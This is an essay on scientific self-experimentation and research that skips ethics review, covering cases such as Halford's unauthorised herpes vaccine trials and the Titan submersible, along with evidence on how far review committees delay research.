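Kennedy was therefore about a decade early with one kind of measurement, but it isn't clear that this helped anyone make further progress. In 2017 the ethicist Laura Specker Sullivan told Proto that nobody else was working with his electrodes, so nobody could verify his results. Scientia's *The Quest for Lifetime Neural Interfaces* (2025), a promotional profile, still credits him with six human implants, in the same five patients and himself. His work with the five patients, which he did with the FDA's permission, did contribute to the field.

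### Asking a committee first

"You can't do science by committee," Kennedy told Engber. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, had already run a comparable experiment on himself with a committee's approval. In March 2002, surgeons at a hospital in Oxford put an array of 100 electrodes into the median nerve of his left arm, which serves much of the hand. Warwick used the signals to drive an electric wheelchair. From New York, he opened and closed a robotic hand in Reading over the internet, and felt pulses in his nerve that indicated how hard the hand was gripping. His wife, Irena, had electrodes placed in her own arm so that the two could exchange simple signals.

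Warwick and his colleagues reported in *Archives of Neurology* in 2003 that he had no infection and no noticeable loss of feeling or movement in the hand. The implant was removed after 96 days, about as long as Kennedy's electronics lasted. Warwick's experiment has the weakness of any study of one person, which review did not fix. But his surgeons worked in a hospital rather than a clinic for medical tourists, and an outside body assessed the risks before the operation.

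Warwick's operation was also much less risky than Kennedy's. If it had gone wrong, he might have lost the use of a hand, but he would have known at once and could have told the surgeons to remove the array. His case shows that a committee will sometimes let a healthy scientist have an implant, but it doesn't show that one would have approved Kennedy's.

In 2012 Russell Poldrack, a neuroscientist then at the University of Texas at Austin, asked his university's review board to let him scan his own brain regularly. The board decided that the project did not count as research on human subjects, so he went ahead without its approval. Proto reports that he was scanned twice a week for 18 months, before eight in the morning to get a cheaper rate, and gave blood every week. He rarely looked at the results as they came in, for fear that thinking about them would change what the scanner picked up.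 A subject's knowledge can distort any self-experiment, and Poldrack's thoughts were also part of what he was measuring.

With researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, Poldrack produced the most detailed map yet made of the connections in one person's brain. He published the data for anyone to use. Other groups have used them, and his standard equipment made this easy. His experiment was far more useful than Kennedy's and far less dangerous.

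### Weak current at home

Tens of thousands of people have bought a device that passes a weak electric current through the scalp, a technique called transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS). The current is too weak to make nerve cells fire, but it may make them slightly more or less ready to do so, depending on its direction. Researchers have tested tDCS for depression, stroke and much else. Amateurs began building their own devices in late 2011, and companies soon sold them ready-made. Scientific American reports that one seller, Caputron, distributed more than 10,000 in 2015 and more than 20,000 in 2016.

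In a 2015 survey, *Researchers' perspectives on scientific and ethical issues with transcranial direct current stimulation*, 219 of 265 researchers had already tried tDCS on themselves, mostly to test equipment or because they felt they should experience it before giving it to others. Of the 63 who described the experience, 46 felt little or nothing, 11 found it moderately unpleasant, and one reported chronic migraine.

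Anna Wexler, who studies home users of transcranial stimulation, surveyed 339 customers of seven companies in 2016. According to *DIY and Regulatory Aspects of Transcranial Stimulation*, 83.5% were men and the average age was 45. Most wanted to sharpen their minds, but *Using Remotely Supervised At-Home TES for Enhancing Mental Resilience* reports that 31.5% had bought a device to treat their own depression. More than 40% had done more sessions than scientific or clinical protocols call for, and 8.4% had done over 100. Some had tried to exceed the usual limit of two milliamps but could not do so with their devices.

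*The Social Context of “Do-It-Yourself” Brain Stimulation* (Wexler, 2017) lists tingling, headache, dizziness and red skin as common side effects, with occasional burns. Wexler found no reports of serious harm on the users' forums. Supervised patients have much the same complaints. *Home use of low-intensity transcranial electrical stimulation in clinical practice* describes a home trial for depression in which patients felt burning in about 45% of 1,149 sessions, but rated a side effect as severe in only about 2%, and none caused lasting harm.

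Many of the people Wexler had interviewed a few years earlier no longer used their devices. A device that clearly improved memory or mood would probably have kept more of them, even after the novelty wore off and despite the nuisance of electrodes. The forums have not produced much science either. *Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine* found no organised effort to collect home users' data.

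In 2016 four neuroscientists wrote an open letter, signed by 39 others, to people who stimulate their own brains with electric current at home. They explained that the current reaches more of the brain than the area under the electrodes, that the same settings can affect two people in opposite ways, and that nobody knew what a long run of sessions would do. They also warned that improving one ability might impair another, but they did not tell people to stop.

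*Long-term use of tDCS* (Malbois, Hurst and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which volunteers received brain stimulation for six days while learning new numerical material. When the current was applied over a region at the back of the brain, they learned faster but used what they had learned less automatically. When it was applied over a region at the front, they learned more slowly but used the material more automatically. A home user who tracked only his speed of learning would have missed this trade-off and considered stimulation at the back a success.

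Malbois and colleagues judge the overall danger low. Used within current safety limits, tDCS has caused no known serious or irreversible injury, and studies of unsupervised users find that they mostly follow the guidelines. These findings are compatible with Wexler's figures if people respect the limits on each session but do too many sessions. Trials longer than a few weeks are still scarce, though, and most measure only changes in the condition being treated.

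Trials have also found a risk of mania or hypomania, its milder form. This side effect is especially awkward for someone treating his own depression, because in the early stages of mania he may feel wonderful, sleep little and see no reason to stop using the device. He would record this in his diary as improvement, while a doctor who knew him might consider it an emergency.

Malbois and colleagues advise home users to test their own thinking regularly and to ask people close to them to point out changes they might not notice themselves. The advice would be stronger if users also agreed with those people beforehand on what would make them stop, because someone who is already affected may dispute a warning. Users interviewed for *Stakeholder perspectives on non-invasive brain stimulation* wanted tighter regulation of the devices and a professional they could reach in an emergency. Someone who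 lives alone and buys a device online may have nobody to notice that he has changed.

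## How the risk reaches other people

Someone who misjudges a brain stimulator at home mostly harms himself. William Halford, a microbiologist at Southern Illinois University (SIU), also started with his own body, but within five years he was flying strangers to a Caribbean island for injections of his herpes vaccine. Many of his emails survive and document how he went from experimenting on himself to experimenting on others.

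### William Halford's herpes vaccine

Halford had a doctorate but was not a physician, and he did not have herpes. His vaccine was a live herpes virus that he had weakened by genetic engineering. Doctors already use weakened live viruses to vaccinate against measles and mumps, but such viruses can occasionally regain their strength. The large drug companies were working on other kinds of herpes vaccine. In 2009 and 2010 the US National Institutes of Health had funded him to develop his vaccine in animals.

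In February 2011 doctors diagnosed him with a rare nasal cancer. The tumour responded to treatment by August, but he doubted he would live long enough to take a vaccine through ordinary trials. According to Illinois Times, he injected himself more than two dozen times and also injected three family members. He reported no complications in any of them and concluded that the vaccine was safe.

By February 2012 he was emailing a subject outside his family. He wrote that the research conflicted with the law and had to stay confidential, and he called the FDA's system for vaccines a "hopelessly broken quagmire". HHS quoted the email ten years later, when it closed its inquiry. SIU's review board found evidence that he had injected at least 15 people besides himself between 2011 and 2014. He had never sent the board a plan for testing the vaccine on anyone.

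KFF Health News' *Years Before Heading Offshore, Herpes Researcher Experimented On People In U.S* describes four sessions in the summer and autumn of 2013, when Halford injected his vaccine into at least eight people who had herpes, in two hotels near his laboratory. He did not get their written consent, and he raised the dose over time. On 23 September he told the group that each of them had received about 150 million infectious units, and that the first of these injections was thirty to forty times as strong as what others had received in August. He called the session a "real test" of the vaccine's safety, which implies that injecting himself had not proved it safe.

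In 2015 Halford founded the company Rational Vaccines with Agustín Fernández III, a Hollywood filmmaker with no background in science. Fernández had approached him in 2011 and, by Halford's account in BioWorld, badgered him for months about taking the vaccine forward. Fernández also let Halford inject him. Terri Warren, a nurse practitioner who had worked with Halford on an IRB-approved study of a blood test, refused to help with the new trial because she thought he had "lost perspective".

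Between April and August 2016, the company flew 20 people with herpes, most of them American, to the island of St. Kitts for three injections. No IRB reviewed the trial. KFF Health News' *Offshore Human Testing Of Herpes Vaccine Stokes Debate Over U.S. Safety Rules* reports that Halford failed to secure one, while Fernández said in proto.life's *Peter Thiel’s Investment in a Vaccine Company Isn’t as Shady* that Halford thought a board unnecessary, partly because the volunteers already had herpes and partly because he had screened them strictly and given them a full consent form. Fernández also said Halford told him he had the island's approval. But the health ministry of St. Kitts and Nevis said nobody had ever approached it, according to a statement quoted in Offord's *Recipients of Experimental Herpes Vaccine File Lawsuit*.

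The consent form did disclose that the vaccine did not meet normal manufacturing standards, as AJMC reports, and that Halford was bypassing the FDA. Volunteers who finished the course were to get an extra $500, an incentive to stay similar to the one the yellow fever board gave Antonio Benigno.

Halford gave the injections in a house. KFF Health News' *Desperate Quest For Herpes Cure Launched ‘Rogue’ Trial* draws partly on interviews with five of the 20 volunteers, three of whom described symptoms. A web developer in his twenties felt tired and had ringing in his ears after one dose. Halford blamed a cold, and the man did not go back. A Colorado woman had numbness and then a 30-day herpes outbreak after her second dose, and Halford suggested that a mosquito-borne virus had caused her early symptoms. When she raised her doubts in a café, she said, Fernández kept reminding her that she had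 signed the form and known the risks. Halford then removed her from the trial. A Californian had severe stomach pain after taking all three doses, and Halford later told him that another version of the virus had got into the guts of mice and killed them.

The form had promised a year of follow-up, but Halford stopped sending questionnaires to the two people who left the trial early. This also affected the results. That October the company announced "stunning reductions in herpes symptoms" among the 17 people who had completed the course, a group that did not include the web developer or the Colorado woman.

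In December 2016 the journal *Future Virology* rejected a paper in which Halford described both the trial and his own injections. One reviewer called it "partly a vision, partly science, and partly wishful thinking" and found that the data showed neither safety nor efficacy. The company still raised about $7 million in 2017, ten times what its founders had gathered for the first trial, from investors including firms belonging to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and a critic of the FDA. Another investor, the retired banker Bartley Madden, called the vaccine "a test case" that would make Americans demand action against the agency. Fernández said that the new investors had required the company to professionalise its science and seek FDA approval. Halford died in June 2017, aged 48.

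### The volunteers who say it helped

Several of Halford's volunteers remain grateful to him. Carolyn Goatley, a software engineer, had three injections in 2013 and told Illinois Times that she never felt misled. Her outbreaks almost stopped, and she could give up antiviral drugs. Her nerve pain from herpes disappeared for two years and came back milder. Richard Mancuso, who took part in the St. Kitts trial, used to have 25 to 30 outbreaks a year. After the injections he had none for 15 months, and by 2022 he had three or four a year.

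Doctors had dismissed many of these patients' pain. Halford took it seriously, and according to Science History Institute's *The Disappearing Spoon*, that was the main reason they trusted him. He also argued in the rejected paper that the slow official process violated the doctor's oath to do no harm, because people with herpes kept suffering while they waited. He was right that delay harms people, and anyone who defends prior review has to account for that harm.

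Mancuso's improvement is large enough to be interesting, but herpes outbreaks vary a great deal and often become rarer over the years. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much he would have improved had he not taken the vaccine.

Halford ran the trial without a placebo group, so neither his supporters nor his critics could prove whether he had helped or hurt them. The lack of a comparison group weakens peptide users' complaints too.

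Fernández says a follow-up study in 2021, five years after the trial, found "remarkable safety" and "no side effects". The company had not published the study when he said this, and the two St. Kitts volunteers who were suing the company said they were still ill.

### How the inquiries ended

Three volunteers sued Rational Vaccines in March 2018, two from the St. Kitts trial and one from the hotel injections. KFF Health News' *Participants In Rogue Herpes Vaccine Research Take Legal Action* reports that they sought compensation for medical costs, pain and suffering, and loss of dignity. The company moved the case to federal court that April, according to Law360's *Graham et al v. Rational Vaccines Inc* (2018). Jonathan Zenilman, an expert on sexually transmitted diseases whom the plaintiffs paid to testify, described worse outbreaks, nerve pain and difficulty thinking. The company disputed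 the claims, and the case was still pending in late 2022.

The FDA probably had no jurisdiction over the St. Kitts trial, but it did over the Illinois injections. By April 2018 its criminal investigators were interviewing witnesses across the country, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Launches Criminal Investigation Into Unauthorized Herpes Vaccine Research*. SIU gave the agency more than 2,000 documents under subpoena and paused its own investigation on the agency's orders. More than four years later, the FDA had neither let SIU resume nor brought charges. The government of St. Kitts also announced an investigation, but no findings have emerged.

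The HHS office that oversees research on human subjects closed its case in September 2022 without imposing sanctions. SIU had promised to apply the federal rules to all its research, whoever paid for it, but its lawyer argued that Halford had acted secretly and outside his job. The office did not fully accept this but doubted it could disprove it. It thought the 2016 trial was probably outside its authority because Rational Vaccines had run it without federal money for research on people. SIU co-owned a patent on the vaccine and had publicised Halford's work, so it stood to profit if he succeeded, but it suffered little when he failed.

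### Daniel Zagury's AIDS vaccine

Halford injected other people about a year after he injected himself. Daniel Zagury gave his HIV vaccine to children in Zaire soon after injecting himself in 1986. The vaccine contained a protein from the virus, and The Scientist's *So They Say* reports that he tried it on himself before publishing any tests in animals, although scientific custom required publishing them first.

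He had more reason for urgency than most. AIDS was then untreatable, and in some African cities as many as a quarter of young adults had the virus. Colleagues described him as passionate about speeding up vaccine research. The Los Angeles Times article *Large-Scale Tests of AIDS Vaccine Sought* reports that in 1988 he told an international conference he hoped to start a large trial in Africa and Europe by the end of the year, but admitted that he did not yet have a vaccine suitable for hundreds of people.

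Although Zagury had experimented on himself, the children in Zaire could not consent for themselves. Halford's volunteers were at least adults who had sought him out.

### The Titan submersible

Engineers also test their work on themselves. Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, piloted the company's submersible Titan on trips to the wreck of the Titanic. On 18 June 2023 Titan's hull collapsed during a dive, killing Rush and the four others on board. KION names the other four as the businessmen Hamish Harding and Shahzada Dawood, Dawood's 19-year-old son Suleman, and the French diver Paul-Henri Nargeolet.

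The wreck lies 3,880 metres down, where the pressure is nearly 380 times that at the surface. OceanGate built the main part of the hull from layers of carbon fibre and glued it to titanium rings. Rush insisted on this design despite failed model tests and opposition from the industry, according to Fox News' *Damning details revealed in OceanGate submersible final report*.

Builders normally have independent experts review a vessel of this kind, but nobody did so for Titan, according to The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight*. OceanGate argued in a 2019 blog post that bringing outsiders up to speed on each new idea would hold back innovation. In 2018, members of the Marine Technology Society, a professional body, wrote to Rush urging him to have the vessel tested under outside supervision. They feared that his approach could lead to a disaster that would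 affect everyone in the industry. The letter is an exhibit on the U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation* page.

Like Halford, Rush went first, taking OceanGate's first full-size hull to nearly 4,000 metres alone in 2018. But the company later replaced that hull, whose layers had separated. Divernet reports that Titan had made only 11 test dives, none deeper than scuba divers go, before it took passengers to the Titanic. The Coast Guard found that Rush seemed to have used inflated dive numbers to make the final hull look better proven than it was.

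NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), a report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, explains how the final hull failed. OceanGate had fitted sensors that recorded the hull's deformation and the sounds it made under pressure. At the end of dive 80, after Titan had surfaced, the hull's carbon fibre layers probably separated. Sensor data from later dives showed the damage, but the company analysed the data incorrectly and kept diving. After dive 82, something investigators could not identify weakened the hull further. On dive 88, part of the hull buckled.

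When each dive wears out a hull, a long record of safe dives is misleading evidence that the next one will be safe. OceanGate had not done the tests needed to find out how many dives its hull could survive, and it did not know the hull's original strength. Its passengers had signed waivers, but nobody at the company could have told them how likely they were to die.

The Coast Guard's own 335-page report, published in August 2025, concluded that the disaster was preventable and put much of the blame on Rush. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the report's finding of "intentional skirting of regulations" by OceanGate, and reports that the company fired employees and threatened to fire others to stop staff raising safety concerns. The company had also left the submersible outdoors during a Canadian winter to save money.

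Carrier Management (2025) describes how OceanGate avoided the rules on small passenger vessels. It called its paying customers "mission specialists" and its submersibles research vessels, although former customers and staff told investigators that people came only for the ride. Peptide sellers use the word "research" in much the same way. The Coast Guard found that Rush's negligence had contributed to the deaths of the other four people aboard, and said it would have referred the case to the Department of Justice if he had survived. The NTSB also faulted the authorities, because American rules and voluntary international guidance were too weak to make OceanGate follow the industry's standards.

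### Injury, infection and lost records

The most obvious harm is direct injury to participants, as in the Titan accident. The accident also affected people who had not agreed to take part. OceanGate had not told rescue services about its expedition, and the NTSB concluded that searchers would probably have found Titan sooner if it had, which would have saved time and resources, although nobody could have rescued the crew.

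Halford's live herpes vaccine could, in principle, have infected people outside his trial, because herpes spreads mainly through sex and the vaccine strain might spread the same way. A Texas man who volunteered in 2013 had type 1 herpes, which usually causes sores on the face, while the vaccine was a weakened form of type 2, which usually affects the genitals. After his second injection he developed a burning rash and a blister. He fears that the vaccine gave him a second kind of herpes, and experts who reviewed his medical details for KFF Health News thought it possible. Halford wrote back that he had not expected that the vaccine strain could reactivate, but might have to reconsider.

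The company's defence that its volunteers already had herpes doesn't apply to this man or to anyone's partner. Halford also told some subjects to stop taking certain medicines. Daily antiviral drugs make people with herpes less likely to infect their partners, so someone who stops taking them because he believes an unproven vaccine has cured him puts his partner at greater risk. No partner is known to have caught the vaccine strain, but Halford had no system for finding out whether any had.

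Halford also left very few records for anyone who fell ill later. SIU found doses of the vaccine in his freezer but no protocol or consent documents from the early experiments. He told Fernández that he had made the St. Kitts vaccine outside the United States, but did not say where. After that trial, he gave one volunteer booster shots at an office in Springfield, Illinois. The man has no record of them and does not know whether they contained the same strain, so a doctor treating him now could not find out what he was injected with. HHS said it closed the case partly because more information would be hard to obtain, since Halford was dead and his staff had left.

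OceanGate kept its sensor data, which investigators used to work out when the hull was damaged and which dives should never have happened. Nobody can trace what happened to Halford's volunteers in this way.

### Damage to a whole field

An unreviewed experiment that goes wrong can also hurt researchers who followed the rules. SIU School of Medicine (2018) announced that it no longer took part in any research on the herpes virus or the vaccine. Fernández admitted that the controversy had at times made it hard to raise money, and even Mancuso thinks that Halford's methods may have delayed the vaccine. According to the Daily Herald, Zagury's experiments cast a negative light on the whole search for an AIDS vaccine.

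Submersible builders are affected in a similar way. Some had paid for outside certification when the law did not require it. Now, because of a company that ignored the industry's advice, the NTSB wants the Coast Guard to write binding rules that the whole industry will have to adapt to. Those rules may be good for passengers, and careful builders may even welcome them.

The harm a scandal does to colleagues is easy to overstate. A scandal can also improve a field, as the Tuskegee syphilis study did by prompting the law on research review. Herpes vaccine research continued elsewhere. Colleagues' losses are mostly in trust and funding, and these are hard to measure or blame on one person.

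### Why sharing the risk persuades people

Halford, Zagury and Rush all took the risk themselves, and at least in Halford's and Rush's cases this seems to have reassured other people. Fernández became so convinced that he let Halford inject him, then invested his own money in the company. CBS News quotes the Coast Guard's finding that Rush's overconfidence led staff, contractors and passengers to play down safety concerns. Deliso (2025), in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*, reports that Rush had been warned repeatedly that his submersible was dangerous.

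Lawrence Altman, who wrote the history of self-experimentation, told the Daily Herald that a researcher's willingness to go first "should be reassuring" to the people who later get the treatment. George Annas disagreed, arguing that the researcher's confidence should not affect whether others receive it. Altman has a point, because a person's willingness to board his own submersible is good evidence that he doesn't expect it to kill his passengers. But whether he is right depends on how well he can detect the danger.

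Suppose a passenger initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a hull is sound. Its builder would ride in a sound hull 95% of the time. If he trusts a monitoring system that he misreads, he might also ride in a flawed hull 90% of the time. Seeing him climb aboard should then raise the passenger's confidence to only about 51%, because he would probably have climbed aboard either way. If he were good at spotting flaws and would ride in a flawed hull only 10% of the time, the passenger's confidence should rise to about 90%. The builder is equally brave in both cases, so the passenger needs to know how good his tests are, which an independent engineer could have told the passenger.

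Halford was badly placed to detect some of the harms that worried his volunteers. He did not have herpes, so his own injections could not show whether the vaccine made outbreaks worse. The cancer treatment that had weakened his immune system made him a useful test of whether the live virus would run out of control, but it might also have muted a reaction that a healthy person would have had. Since he expected to die within a few years, he had little to fear from a harm that took decades to appear, but some of the people he flew to St. Kitts were in their twenties.

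## Whether skipping review speeds discovery

William Halford had a point that delay harms patients. Researchers have tried to measure how much delay comes from ethics committees, regulatory approval of products, and security rules on dangerous germs. A finding about ethics committees may not hold for product approval, and none of these studies followed people who skipped review.

### How long a committee takes

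An ethics committee usually takes one to three months to approve a study. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015) reports that applications in New South Wales spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012. Committees had them for 45 of those days and researchers for the other 32, presumably to make changes. For *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, investigators sent two study plans to 34 boards, none of which objected to either plan. The median wait for a decision was 38.5 days and the longest was 130.

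Much of the wait before a study starts comes from steps other than ethics review. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* followed 14 American sites that joined the same study. On average they took 45 days to submit the plan, 14 days to get it approved and another 30 days to begin, so board approval took up about a sixth of the time. *Experiences of recruiting to a pilot trial of Cardiac Rehabilitation* describes a British trial for people with bowel cancer. The ethics committee approved the trial in about a month, but the three hospitals took 45, 331 and 359 days from the original application to give management permission. The application to the slowest hospital had gone to the wrong person.

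Someone who works outside any institution avoids all of these steps, so skipping review probably seems to save much more time than the committee alone would have taken.

Some committees are very slow, though. One genetic study of critically ill patients sought approval in 18 European countries. Half gave it within a month, but six took more than six months. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* reports that Hungary took more than two years, including a rejection and an appeal, and by then it was too late to recruit any hospitals there.

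### One trial, many committees

The wait grows when a trial runs at many hospitals and each has its own board. A European study of traumatic brain injury, which only observed patients, submitted the same protocol at 66 centres. The median time to approval was 114 days, according to *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*. Centres in Serbia and Romania had an answer in a day, while one in the UK waited 535 days.

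Repeated applications also cost money. *The high costs of getting ethical and site-specific approvals for multi-centre research* compares two mostly low-risk Australian studies. Approvals took 38% of the budget of the study covering 50 hospitals and 2% of the budget of the study covering 11. Both needed extra time from their funder.

Silberman and Kahn's review, *Burdens on research imposed by institutional review boards*, concluded that boards do burden research, but that nobody could yet say by how much. They did think that having several local boards review the same trial was likely to be burdensome. The repetition doesn't clearly protect anyone either. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* notes that boards often contradict one another about the same trial, and that some findings suggest duplicate reviews make a study less likely to meet ethical standards.

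One remedy is to let a single board decide for every site in a study. Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues (2026) report in *Ten years of Central IRB review* that the US National Institutes of Health has required this for multi-site studies since 2018, and its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services, since 2020. Their network of stroke trials has used a single board since 2014. Each hospital first has to sign an agreement to rely on that board, which took a median of about 30 days at the start. When the network replaced the agreements years later, hospitals took more than 100 days on average, partly because nobody felt any urgency.

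Hospitals are also reluctant to give up local review. *ACTIV trials*, on American trials of COVID-19 treatments, describes many sites that added their own reviews even though they had to use a single board. In the European brain injury project, central approval took a median of 138 days, compared with 50 for local approval.

Joshua Pearce, an engineering professor who wants patients to have more control over research, continues his criticism of ethics review in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* (2026). He cites a median of 216 days from a study's kickoff call to approval by a central board, and 784 days from the first submission to a regulator to the opening of a stroke trial site. Both figures include work that a committee doesn't do. His most useful evidence is an experiment with a "Real-Time IRB", which cut the board's turnaround from 63 days to 18.8.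 That result is hard to reconcile with his critic Min-Fu Tsan's earlier reply that there was no evidence of boards delaying trials. But the experiment also shows that researchers can recover most of the lost time without abolishing review.

### Counting the lives lost to delay

In 2011 the doctor Simon Whitney and the law professor Carl Schneider proposed a way of turning months of delay into deaths:

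lives lost = eligible patients per month × fall in the death rate × months of delay × rise in the share of patients treated

ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, recruited about 17,200 patients in 16 countries between 1985 and 1987. Britain supplied 6,000 of them and the United States only 400. British doctors could get consent by just mentioning the research, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. By one estimate, the trial would have finished about eight months sooner if the United States had recruited as many patients a month as Britain.

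The treatments cut the death rate by 5.6 percentage points, about 19,633 American patients a month were eligible, and the share who got the drug eventually rose by 75 percentage points. These figures give an estimate of about 6,600 lives. Whitney and Schneider got 6,538, presumably from unrounded inputs.

The formula's estimate of deaths rises in proportion to the delay, so uncertainty about the delay carries over to the estimate. The trial's investigators thought six months was a safer estimate of the delay, which would give about 4,900 deaths. If Americans had enrolled at the British rate per head, the trial would have finished 20 months earlier, and the formula would give more than 16,000 deaths. Whitney and Schneider conceded that they could not prove how much of the delay the consent rules had caused.

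Hunter makes the more basic objection that most of the ISIS-2 delay came from asking patients for proper consent, which doctors owe them whether or not a committee requires it. He would blame regulation only for the procedural wait. By the same formula, the 77 days that applications spent in review in New South Wales would mean 2,087 deaths, which is still a lot. Hunter is right about consent in general, but a long form may not be the best way to inform somebody who is having a heart attack, so reformers can fairly blame the rules for part of the consent delay.

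ISIS-2 was also unusual because it found a large benefit for a common and deadly condition. Many trials find that a treatment doesn't work, and delaying those doesn't keep a life-saving treatment from patients. The average over all research would be far lower than 6,538 deaths per trial, but nobody has calculated it.

Finally, Hunter argues that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so a committee delays each study without much reducing the total amount of research. This holds for a laboratory that can submit its next plan while it finishes the current study. It holds less well for a new drug, because researchers can't settle the plan for the second trial until the first has shown which doses are safe. Three consecutive trials, each with a 77-day wait, would involve more than seven months of waiting.

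Astral Codex Ten makes this case most strongly, in a review of a later book by Whitney. It estimates that the stricter American system in place since the 1990s prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands by stopping life-saving studies. The second figure could be right even if the ISIS-2 estimate is several times too high. Both of the review's figures are guesses, though, because nobody records the deaths that committees prevent or the studies that researchers never begin.

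### Devices that moved to lighter rules

Medical devices offer a better test, because the FDA has changed the rules for some of them and not others. It sorts devices into three classes. Makers of class III devices, the riskiest, generally need clinical evidence before they can sell them, and the process costs about $75 million on average. Makers of class II devices usually have to show only that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which costs $24 million on average. Class I devices generally need no approval, only a registered factory.

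Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied 12 types of device that the FDA moved from class III to class II, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, and 56 that it moved from class II to class I. Rogers compared the change in each type with the change over the same years in similar types whose rules stayed the same.

After device types moved from class III to class II, patents and new device submissions rose by at least 140% relative to the comparison groups, and later patents cited the new ones two to three times as often. The number of new firms entering each device type rose from about one to about seven per decade. The least experienced firms increased their submissions most, which suggests that the old rules had protected established companies. Some of the early increase came from products that firms had already developed, but patents kept rising for years. Moves from class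 II to class I had weaker effects on invention. Patents rose by 62%, but not significantly relative to Rogers's preferred comparison group. Prices of procedures that used the devices fell by 32%.

Reports of serious harm did not change consistently after moves from class III to class II, though Rogers's preferred comparison suggests that hospitalisations rose. After moves from class II to class I, reported hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71%.

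Rogers attributes the fall mainly to lawsuits. A company whose device the FDA had cleared could use the clearance as a defence in court, and it lost that defence when the FDA dropped the requirement. Large firms, which have the money to pay damages, improved safety more than small ones, which can go bankrupt instead. When the FDA freed another group of devices from review in 2015, their makers had no such defence to lose, and safety did not improve.

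If this explanation is right, lighter review works when injured people can sue someone who can pay damages. People who buy peptides from untraceable sellers can't do that, and patients at Montana's clinics may not be able to either.

The study also covers only established devices, and the FDA tended to move those with better safety records to a lower class. Older types did better after a change. Rogers estimates that moving a type from class III to class II makes safety worse on average if the type is less than about 30 years old, and that moving one from class II to class I does so if it is less than about 63 years old. Most of the treatments that people now want to try without permission are far younger. Rogers also measured the effect of rules on selling a product, and researchers who want to test one on patients may still need an ethics committee's approval.

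### Devices that Europe approved first

For newer devices, the best comparison is between the United States and Europe, which long allowed companies to sell many devices on less evidence than the FDA required. In a 2016 study in the BMJ, Thomas Hwang and colleagues followed 309 heart, nerve and orthopaedic devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that 62 of the 232 devices approved first in Europe (27%) later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%). Hwang and colleagues estimated that the rate was nearly three times as high for devices approved first in Europe.

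The FDA had not approved about 100 of those 232 devices. Some may have failed its review, which would be evidence that review catches problems, but many makers may never have applied. Companies may also have chosen to launch their riskier products in Europe first, whatever the rules were. The study counted alerts, not injuries, and did not count the patients who benefited from earlier access.

For devices that needed a full new American approval, the median gap between Europe and the United States was about three years. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, found gaps of three to seven years for heart devices. The benefit of selling earlier may be smaller than these gaps suggest, because a company still has to persuade doctors that its device works. Hwang told TCTMD that research by Matthew Grennan showed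 European doctors hardly used new devices until the trial results came out.

Economists have also tried to weigh both sides for drugs. Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 American law on drug approval cost consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on every prescription, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. That estimate depended on his judgement of how many of the drugs that never appeared would have been any good. A later working paper on an FDA programme that sped up reviews estimated a benefit of $18 billion to $31 billion against a loss of 55,600 years of life, which it valued at $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, according to Bioethics Today's *The value of lives lost and extended*. FDA reviewers still examined every drug under that programme, so the result supports quicker review but isn't evidence of what would happen without review.

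### Research on dangerous germs

After the attacks of 2001, Congress passed two laws that tightened control of germs that terrorists might use. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, with the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* as a control. After the laws, more researchers published more papers and more organisations collaborated, but each paper cost two to five times as much. Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, reports that anthrax research fell from 17 papers per million dollars to three. Ebola research fell from 14 to six, according to Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*.

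Researchers who spoke to the team blamed paperwork and security, and some said their work took twice as long. The Army virologist Lisa Hensley told Grant that she got clearance for the highest-security laboratory in about a month in 1998, while a newcomer in 2010 needed six to nine months to start training in a lower-security one. Scientists also had to record the exact volumes they moved between containers inside a laboratory.

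The cost per paper is still a poor measure of the rules' effect, because the government was also sharply increasing the field's funding. If a budget grows tenfold and the number of papers doubles, the cost per paper rises fivefold even without new rules. Some of the money did pay for guards, cameras and walls that the laws required. A comparison with *Klebsiella* research can separate the effect of the rules from that of the funding only if *Klebsiella* funding grew as fast.

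The laws were meant to prevent theft and terrorism, but the study did not estimate how much they reduced either risk. A laboratory that had a vial of anthrax stolen but kept publishing at the old rate would have looked more efficient than a secure laboratory that published less.

### What review catches

There is much less evidence of the benefits of ethics committees than of their burdens. Hunter, who defends the committees, admits that the evidence of benefits is weak and mostly indirect. Researchers have studied the letters in which committees ask for changes and inferred what harms the changes would prevent, most of them fairly minor. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* found little or no published data on the outcomes of committees' reviews, including whether their consent forms help people understand a study.

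Even good data might not settle whether skipping review speeds discovery. In one international study, the researchers complained that an overzealous committee had hampered the New Zealand part. Hunter points out that one could equally say only the New Zealand committee had spotted the risks.

Boards may also approve low-quality trials. *Flying Blind* (Shum, Hey and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research suggesting that many boards do not systematically assess a trial's scientific merit. Hurley adds that if one commercial board rejects a company's plan, the company can try another.

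Review committees' decision letters don't record the plans that researchers never submit, or improve before submitting, because they know somebody will read them. A committee at home would probably have spared Phil Kennedy the injuries from his brain operation in Belize, but a study of decision letters would not have counted those prevented injuries.

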